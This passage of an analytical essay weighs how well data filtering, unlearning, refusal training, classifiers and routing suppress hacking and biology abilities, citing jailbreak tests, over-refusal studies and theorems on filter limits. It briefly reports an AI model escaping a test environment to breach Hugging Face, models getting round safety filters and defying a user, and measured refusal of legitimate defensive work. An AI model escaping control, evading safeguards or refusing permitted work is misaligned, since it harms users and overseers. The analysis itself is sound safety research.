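O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, rather than for tendencies such as rudeness. Rudeness, like the attitudes in the Llama 2 experiments, takes no special knowledge. In other researchers' experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour, even after safety training.

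It is less clear when skills can be removed. Routing could remove the skill of speaking Spanish because Spanish text is easy to recognise. Cloud and colleagues also used routing to separate two behaviours in a simple game, where one part of the network learned to walk to diamonds and another to ghosts. This worked even when they labelled only a small share of the games. So whether an ability can be removed may depend mainly on whether the examples that teach it can be separated from the rest of the training data.

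Filtering training data probably can't keep many dangerous skills out of a model. Finding a security flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing an ordinary bug, and a model can learn it from any large collection of code. Consistent with this, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at finding and exploiting software flaws after the company removed cyber-related data. Planning is probably even harder to filter out, because almost any account of people organising something could teach a little of it.

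Current filters also aren't designed to find the text that teaches a skill. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text *about* medicine, while the ideal filter would remove whatever text makes the model better at medicine. The two often overlap for facts, but a text can improve a skill without mentioning its possible uses. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons is ordinary biology. A filter broad enough to remove it all would make the model useless for biology. They hope that routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities, but accept that removing one ability may necessarily damage others that depend on it.

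Skills that remain after filtering, such as searching and reading papers, can also make the missing facts easier to replace. O'Brien therefore expects aggressive filtering to work "for a time" but not to keep working as models improve.

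## What suppression and removal cost in usefulness

The argument's second premise, that suppression strong enough to matter leaves a model nearly useless for the task, is generally false. Filtering out dangerous biology barely lowered models' scores on general tests, and the best recent unlearning method lowered MMLU scores by less than one point. But the premise may hold for skills such as hacking, where defenders and attackers do much the same work. Safeguards against hacking already block many legitimate requests, and attempts to keep the skill out of models have left most of it in place.

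### When the useful work is the dangerous work

Software companies pay people to attack their products. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), quotes Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, on why. A suspected flaw may be impossible to reach, appear only in a rare configuration, or not let an attacker do what the developers fear, and it is almost impossible to tell without trying to reproduce it. A controlled attack shows how much damage the flaw could do and how urgently it needs fixing, and repeating the attack after the repair shows whether the repair worked. A model has to be able to build the attack to do this job, but then it could also build one for a criminal. Virology poses the same problem because vaccine developers need it.

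If Anyone Builds It extends the point from particular jobs to whole plans for using AI safely. One such plan is to build a system that outputs only mathematical proofs, which a separate program checks. This looks safe because people would hardly need to read the output, but someone has to name a theorem whose proof would stop other developers from building dangerous AI. No one who proposed the plan to Yudkowsky and Soares could do so. They complain that people imagine a narrow system when discussing its dangers and a nearly unlimited one when discussing its benefits. Computers overtook humans at chess in the 1990s with little effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT became economically important because it was general.

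This is a good argument against expecting a harmless AI to save the world, but it is much weaker when applied to ordinary work. A protein model can be useful to biologists without changing the world, and the filtered models that Maiwald and colleagues trained were almost as good as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins. Yudkowsky and Soares are also asking how dangerous a useful system must be, not how much honest users lose when a developer restricts one.

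### How often models refuse legitimate requests

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of lost usefulness. It analysed 2,390 requests for help from students defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rate depended heavily on the task.

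| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Even in the worst category, the models helped with more than half of the requests. Losing help with the rest is serious for someone under attack, but the models were still far from useless. All three models date from 2024, and the study covers only security work, so the figures may not apply to newer models or to vaccine researchers.

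The models tended to refuse requests that resembled attacks. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The words were only part of the reason. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt scored 0.83, while one that used only the alarming words and any claims of authorisation scored 0.57.

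Claiming authorisation made the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said something like "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defenders, and 11.6% of the others. Rewording the same requests to leave out the claim lowered the rate to 13.7%. Attackers often pretend to be authorised, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak. The models refused half of the requests that had both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation, though the reported averages imply that there were only about ten of these.

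Other research has found the same difficulty outside computer security. MINT Research's *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety* (2026) describes *Blind Refusal*, a study in which Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali, Seth Lazar and colleagues tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 invented cases. In most cases, a person wanted help getting round a rule that had lost its authority, for instance because it was unjust or absurd. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, and in more than half of those refusals they discussed the reason the rule lacked authority. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped in about 8–11% of cases. Grok-4 helped more often, but it also helped with a third of the control requests. Training a model to refuse less is therefore not enough, because it must also keep refusing the requests it should.

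Developers' own figures are far lower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Claude Opus 4.7 needlessly refused 0.28% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, down from 0.71% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported very low rates of needless refusal for Mythos 5 in the areas it tested.

A model with averages like these could still be much less useful to a few professions. If one harmless request in a hundred concerned security, and a model refused a fifth of those and nothing else, it would refuse only 0.2% of harmless requests overall. But it would refuse about a fifth of the requests from someone who used it only for harmless security work.

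### Complaints from people who defend networks

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, gives an example of a refusal slowing the response to an emergency. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which delayed its response. Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't have switched so easily.

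This is a practitioner's complaint, and Bianco gives no refusal rates of his own. He advises security teams to start recording theirs. Still, the case shows that even if refusals are rare, they can matter a lot, because a team in the middle of an attack may not have time to find another model.

Smaller firms describe more ordinary frustrations. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for an exemption, but the engineer objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any special data-retention arrangement, with no guarantee of approval.

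Even professionals who have passed Anthropic's or OpenAI's checks complain, according to InternetUA, that the same request may get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal the day after. Some teams have moved to open-weight models that they run themselves, and TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports the same trend among companies that sell security products. Confidentiality is another reason to run models locally. Staff at Crowdfense, a firm that looks for software flaws, do their most sensitive work on local models partly because an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars and they don't want it to leave their own systems.

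In all these accounts, people lose access to an ability that the model still has. Developers block the requests because they can't tell who is asking, and they can restore access for someone they trust. True removal would be worse for these users, since passing an identity check wouldn't bring the ability back. They would need a separate model that still had it.

Developers can also preserve more of a model's usefulness by drawing finer distinctions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes safeguards that let everyone use the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The safeguards still block searching for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic says attackers do more often. Defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while outsiders often have only the compiled version. The division is imperfect, because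 anyone can read open-source code, but it restores a common defensive use without unblocking everything.

### Attempts to keep hacking ability out

Blocking requests leaves the ability in the weights, so it can't show how much usefulness a model would lose if the ability were removed. A few recent models provide some evidence of that loss. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, but it didn't explain those efforts in the announcement.

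The efforts to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability clearly didn't ruin the model. Anthropic described it as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in software engineering, and according to The Decoder, its score on a test of reasoning about office documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. But the efforts didn't remove much hacking ability either. thezvi reports that Opus 4.7 scored 96% on one cybersecurity test, the same as Opus 4.6, and 73% on another, where Opus 4.6 scored 74%. In tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.7 made partial progress 45.2% of the time, about twice as often as Opus 4.6, though it rarely produced a complete attack.

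Flat hacking scores might still represent a real reduction, because a model that improves at programming would normally improve at hacking too. To measure the reduction, we would need a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the efforts to reduce its hacking ability. Moonshot made this comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro and found a reduction of only 9.5 percentage points.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, shows how strongly general progress raises hacking ability. Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. The table compares it with the previous Opus model and with Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted access to because of its hacking ability. The testers turned the safeguards off, so the scores reflect what the models could do without them. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a flaw to take control of software.

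| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts producing a full exploit for Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them, although the two were close on many tests of general ability. This suggests that finding flaws comes almost automatically with programming skill, while building exploits is partly a separate skill. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 also did much better than Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests. But the gap may have causes other than cyber training, since the Mythos models differ from Opus 5 in other ways, probably including size.

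The gap was also smaller in more realistic tests. The AI Security Institute judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly protected company networks once it had access to them. Opus 5 completed one such simulated attack in eight of ten attempts.

These models show that mild attempts to reduce hacking ability do little harm to a model's usefulness but don't reduce the ability much. They don't refute the argument when someone puts it as a dilemma, because a developer who reduced the ability much further might seriously damage the model's programming skill.

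### A theorem about refusal and usefulness

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a mathematical reason to expect safety and usefulness to conflict. They consider gradually changing a harmful prompt by adjusting the vectors that represent its tokens. Some changes move the model from refusing towards answering without changing how it interprets the request. The paper calls these *refusal-escape directions*. If refusal depended only on the meaning of a request, these directions would not exist.

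They prove that these directions are a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Training can't directly adjust some of the contributions, such as those from normalisation and residual connections. The attention layers and the small networks between them therefore have to cancel these out, while also doing the work that makes the model useful. The theorem asks whether they can do both. Let E(x) be their combined effect on an input x, and suppose that

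E(x) = Eₕ(x) for every x in a harmful region

E(x) = E_b(x) for every x in a harmless region

Eₕ is the effect needed to leave no escape directions, and E_b is the effect needed to keep the model's harmless behaviour exactly as it should be. If the two functions differ, no choice of weights can satisfy both equations.

The proof relies on the functions being *analytic*, which roughly means that the exact shape of each one on any small stretch determines its shape everywhere else. If you know a sine wave exactly between 0 and 0.1, only one analytic curve can continue it. So if E matches Eₕ throughout the harmful region, it must also match Eₕ in the harmless region, where the developer needs it to differ.

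Almost everything here depends on the word "exactly". Suppose a function should equal 0 whenever x is below −1, where requests are harmless, and 1 whenever x is above 1, where they are harmful. No analytic function can do this perfectly. But the function

1/(1 + e^(−20x))

is analytic, and it misses both targets by no more than about two parts in a billion. A developer would be delighted with a safeguard that good. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a practical defence may only need to make the escape directions weak enough, and they leave the cost of doing that for later work.

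An approximate version of the conflict could still matter where harmful and harmless requests are close together. If the two regions in the example began at −0.01 and 0.01, the 20 in the function would have to become 2,000 to keep the same accuracy, and the function's value would change a hundred times as sharply. Experiments would have to show whether a real neural network can learn such a sharp boundary. Requests from people defending computer networks are probably very close to requests from attackers, which is consistent with the high refusal rates in the student competition.

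The theorem also requires the network's calculations to be analytic throughout a single connected region that contains both harmful and harmless inputs. Some networks divide the space of possible inputs into pieces and calculate differently in each, for example by sending different tokens to different groups of weights. The function computed on harmful inputs can then be unrelated to the one computed on harmless inputs, so the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't apply to a separate program that blocks the request before the model answers.

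The theorem also doesn't show that a model must fail on any prompt that someone could type. It requires the right behaviour for every possible vector in the harmful region, but the prompts people can type are isolated points within that region. Two analytic functions can agree at isolated points and differ elsewhere. For example, sin(πx) equals 0 at every whole number but not in between.

Chen and colleagues also don't prove that Eₕ and E_b differ in every real model, though they think it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were the same. In their experiments on successful jailbreaks of five models with up to 14 billion parameters, nearly all of the shift from refusing to answering occurred along escape directions. This partly follows from how they defined the directions, because they took whatever drove the refusal of the original prompt to be its harmful meaning. The experiments didn't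 measure how much usefulness a developer would lose by closing off these directions.

Developers have recently improved both usefulness and the refusal of harmful requests, despite any unavoidable trade-off between them. Opus 4.7 refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.6, and both gave safe responses to more than 99% of harmful requests in Anthropic's harder tests, according to thezvi. Those tests are probably too easy to reveal the limits of either model.

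### Whether misuse training can cause misbehaviour

Safety training could also make a model less useful by making it behave badly. Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2026), argues in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* that this has already happened. The title alludes to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer politely disobeys an astronaut. Campos says only that AI agents defied a cofounder, Davidad, in a similar way, and blames the models' safeguards against misuse.

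On this account, training a model to resist persistent and sophisticated persuasion requires making it extremely suspicious, and the suspicion spreads to anything near the forbidden subject, including honest requests from the model's own user. Campos compares the effect to trauma and expects it to be worst around cybersecurity. The proposed remedy is for developers to remove most cyber safeguards, including filters that halt the model, and help companies adopt AI for defence. For biological weapons, developers would keep the external filters but drop the training that changes the model itself.

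The student competition somewhat supports the milder part of this claim, since models that refuse more often when a user truthfully says they have permission are treating honest context as a trick. But refusing too much is a much smaller problem than acting against the user, and one incident can't show that the same training causes both.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested, and behaved better than the company's other models in an automated audit. In rare cases during internal use, Opus 5 tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, but it did so to finish the user's task, which doesn't look like suspicion of the user. According to Bianco, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was running with its guardrails deliberately removed. Campos notes that recent incidents cluster around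 cybersecurity tests, but those are also when testers ask models to break into things.

Campos proposes experiments that could settle much of the matter. One would give a model a series of prompts that come gradually closer to cybersecurity and measure whether misbehaviour rises. Another would compare versions of a model with different amounts of safety training and different external filters. The second is the better test because it could separate the effect of the training from the effect of the subject matter.

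Campos also wants developers to work out how many serious cyberattacks used their models, and to drop the built-in safeguards if closed models account for more than half of the attacks. That figure wouldn't show whether safeguards cause misbehaviour. It also wouldn't show that they are useless, since there might have been many more attacks without them.

### Facts, procedures and general skills

How much usefulness a model loses depends largely on the kind of ability removed. Narrow facts are the easiest to separate. Filtering out dangerous biology reduced usefulness so little because few other tasks depend on it. The people who do need those facts, such as some vaccine researchers, may lose nearly everything they wanted from the model, but they are few enough that a developer could check who they are and give them a version that includes the facts.

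Specialist procedures, such as building exploits or carrying out a difficult laboratory protocol, are harder because they combine particular knowledge with skills that many other tasks use. Opus 5's weakness at building exploits suggests that a very capable model can still lack part of such a procedure. But the gap may shrink quickly. The share of attempts that produced a full Firefox exploit rose from 8.8% with Opus 4.8 to 52.4% with Opus 5, without deliberate training on cybersecurity.

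The claim that removing dangerous capabilities makes a model useless is most convincing for general skills such as programming, planning and persuasion. Nobody has shown how to remove the dangerous uses of these skills while keeping the rest. A model that couldn't find security flaws at all would probably also be bad at programming.

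## How suppressed abilities hold up in deployed systems

Because hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill, companies leave it in their strongest models and try to limit how people can use it. By February 2026, the British government's testers had got past the safeguards of every model they had examined. But for the best-defended systems, this now takes experts hours instead of minutes, largely because companies have added filters separate from the model. Anyone running an open-weight model can remove those filters.

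### What testers have found

Testers worry more about *universal jailbreaks*, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, than about jailbreaks that work on one request but may be of little use for the next. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. The safeguards had blocked the answers without removing the ability, as we would expect from the fine-tuning experiments.

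The effort required varied widely. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. However, biology is among the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) gave times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

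More capable models weren't noticeably harder to jailbreak. In the institute's data, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the progress to the effort companies put into their defences.

Results from 2026 show further but uneven progress. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

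Claude Fable 5 did better when it came out in June. Outsiders whom Anthropic had paid to look for flaws found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Narrower jailbreaks still worked. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, counted how many jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a commercial bug-bounty programme, worked on successive Claude models. The number fell from 130 for Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, but 0DIN had to stop testing Fable 5 early. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resisted most of the attacks, but some succeeded.

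The best comparison between companies is *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemistry or hacking. The last column estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

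| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

A score of zero on these tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because they left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, a few months after the AI Security Institute had beaten its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference between those two results, but a skilled person can probably find attacks that these tests miss.

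### Whether an attacker can afford the prompt

These results fit the claim that some prompt will bring back any ability that training has only suppressed. But an attacker still has to find that prompt. Wolf and colleagues' theorem limits how long a working prompt needs to be, not how much time it takes to find one. Similarly, a safe's combination may have only six digits, but a burglar could still need days to guess it.

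A harder search mainly stops people who lack skill or patience. The AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than the seven hours its expert took. A long search also tends to produce many blocked requests, which give the company more chances to notice the attacker, close the account and fix the weakness. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly for this reason.

Making jailbreaks harder to find does much less to stop a determined attacker. Someone prepared to spend months making a biological weapon won't give up because a working prompt takes a day to find. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, and it will keep working until the company fixes it. If developing one takes $2,000 of an expert's time and a hundred people use it, it costs $20 per person.

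Attackers can also choose the model that is easiest to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that a universal jailbreak for hacking requests costs $24 for Grok 4.5. Fable 5 costs much more to jailbreak, but that doesn't stop an attacker who can do the same job with Grok. The $24 estimate is based on FAR.AI's own tools, which took skill to build.

Delay can still be valuable. The AI Security Institute points out that a given level of capability becomes cheaper to develop over time, so less careful developers will eventually reach it too. Strong safeguards on the leading models create what it calls an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about a capability but attackers can't easily use it. If the capability is hacking, defenders could use the strongest models during that time to find and fix flaws in important software.

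### Filters around the model

Companies increasingly rely on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read requests, answers or both and block anything that looks dangerous. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote rules about which content to allow and forbid, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on those examples.

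In automated tests, classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifiers that need more computing. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about one-fortieth as much computing as a simpler version of the new design.

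A separate classifier has advantages over refusal training. Developers can make it strict about one subject and retrain it after a new attack without changing the main model. It can also check the answer, so disguising the request may not be enough. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, with only one complete success, before the institute beat the classifiers with an automated attack. That attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from the usual bans. The institute found the main models' own refusals much easier to get past than the classifiers. It recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one.

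### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic's Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system notifies the user and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers.

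An answer from Opus 4.8 is usually more useful than a refusal, so routing queries to it inconveniences honest users less than refusing them would. But some users are still affected more than others. Anthropic says in a later post on its biology safeguards that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Biologists therefore got little benefit from the new model in their own field, while most other people rarely noticed the safeguards.

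Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons in earlier models. For Mythos-class models, it blocked nearly the whole field of biology, partly because of a test on the viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Without special training for the task, these models beat dedicated protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a classifier can't easily tell the two uses apart. Anthropic planned to narrow the restriction later.

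Routing also leaves an attacker with whatever Opus 4.8 can do. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced full Firefox exploits about a tenth as often as Mythos 5. According to an Anthropic help page, routing also applies to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, though some requests get no answer from any model.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. The company abandoned the policy by the day after launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Like the testers in the sandbagging contest, honest users facing hidden limits can't tell whether a poor answer reflects what the model can do.

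### When a jailbreak adds little

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one.

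Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak was real but gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though the government did lift the controls on 30 June.

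Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a prompt that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only low-risk material. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This supports a milder version of the argument's premise about lost usefulness, because stronger protection makes the model less useful to honest users but leaves it useful for most work.

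Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that if governments withdrew every company's models over one narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop. It suspects that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak. It aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and use monitoring to catch successful attacks quickly.

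People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have found one soon after the launch, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

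Anthropic illustrates the jailbreak severity scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary security scanners detect Log4Shell. A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

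### Theoretical limits on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that uses much less computing than the model can't always recognise dangerous prompts. The proof draws on a cryptographic method of hiding a message so that reading it takes a certain amount of computing. If the model can do that much computing and the filter can't, the model may be able to read a harmful request that the filter can't tell from an ordinary one. The proof depends on widely used but unproved assumptions about how hard certain calculations are.

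The theorem shows that filters that use little compute fail for at least one model, but not that they fail in this way for every model. Ball and colleagues built their model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone used them, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from users of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence that today's filters have the same weakness.

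Making the filter as powerful as the model would avoid the problem, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then trust the filter more than the model. Filtering answers is usually easier, because a hidden request must still lead to an answer that the attacker can use. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters can fail too, even with more computing power than the model, but only when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful. One example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Detailed weapon instructions are usually much easier to recognise as harmful.

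They also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals, which needn't be true when a company filters its own model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the model's internal activity, and Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring both this activity and the model's written reasoning.

Dutt and colleagues ran an experiment to look for a limit on filtering. They gave models adversarial prompts and used filters that could query each model up to 64 times per prompt before selecting one answer. For the simplest filter, the table gives the share of selected answers that the researchers labelled harmful.

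| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3 Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

In Dutt and colleagues' main results, the rates with 64 queries ranged from 9% to 29% across all models and filters. They conclude that harm levels off above zero. The figures support this for the smallest model but much less clearly for the largest. Going from 16 to 64 queries cut the largest model's rate by a quarter, only slightly less than the average cut of 29% for each earlier fourfold increase, so more queries might have lowered it further.

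A bigger problem is that a program labeled answers as harmful by looking for signs such as technical terms for attacks and step-by-step instructions, and no human checked the labels. Advice on preventing an attack could contain the same signs, so some of the remaining answers labeled harmful may have been harmless. The program could also have missed harmful answers written in ordinary words. The Italian study was more careful, counting a jailbreak as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Dutt and colleagues' filters also had to choose one of the model's answers, whereas a company's classifier can block them all.

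The accompanying proof shows only that the share of harmful answers stays above zero when the number of queries is fixed, which would be true even if just one answer in a billion were harmful.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the most sweeping claim, that any set of safeguards will miss some harmful prompts. The argument is based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version of the theorem about the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text.

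Suppose a checker could prove that no program shorter than a million bits prints a certain harmful prompt. We could write a short program that goes through possible proofs until it finds one like this, then prints the prompt the proof is about. Our program would be much shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof. So a reliable checker can never prove such a statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

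However, the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a harmful prompt without proving that statement. A filter that accepted only ten harmless questions would stop every harmful prompt, and nothing in the proof rules it out. Such a filter would make the model nearly useless, but it shows that the theorem doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion. Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks and updating the safeguards. This is sensible, but the record of jailbreaks supports it much better than Gödel's theorem does.

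### When users hold the weights

Classifiers and routing protect a model only while the developer controls the computers it runs on, so they can't protect an open-weight model. Davies estimated that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs to know what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

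This is a much better test for an open-weight model than counting refusals, because it assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals. But the test supported a release only because the model was fairly weak. It can't make a stronger model safe, and it can't account for better training methods or tools that people may later combine with the same weights.

Open-weight models have become much stronger since then. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A joint assessment by the institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models.

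If open-weight models stay this close behind closed ones, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep attackers from getting similar hacking ability for only a few months, unless open-weight developers find protections that last. So far, data filtering has shown more promise for specialised biology than for hacking.
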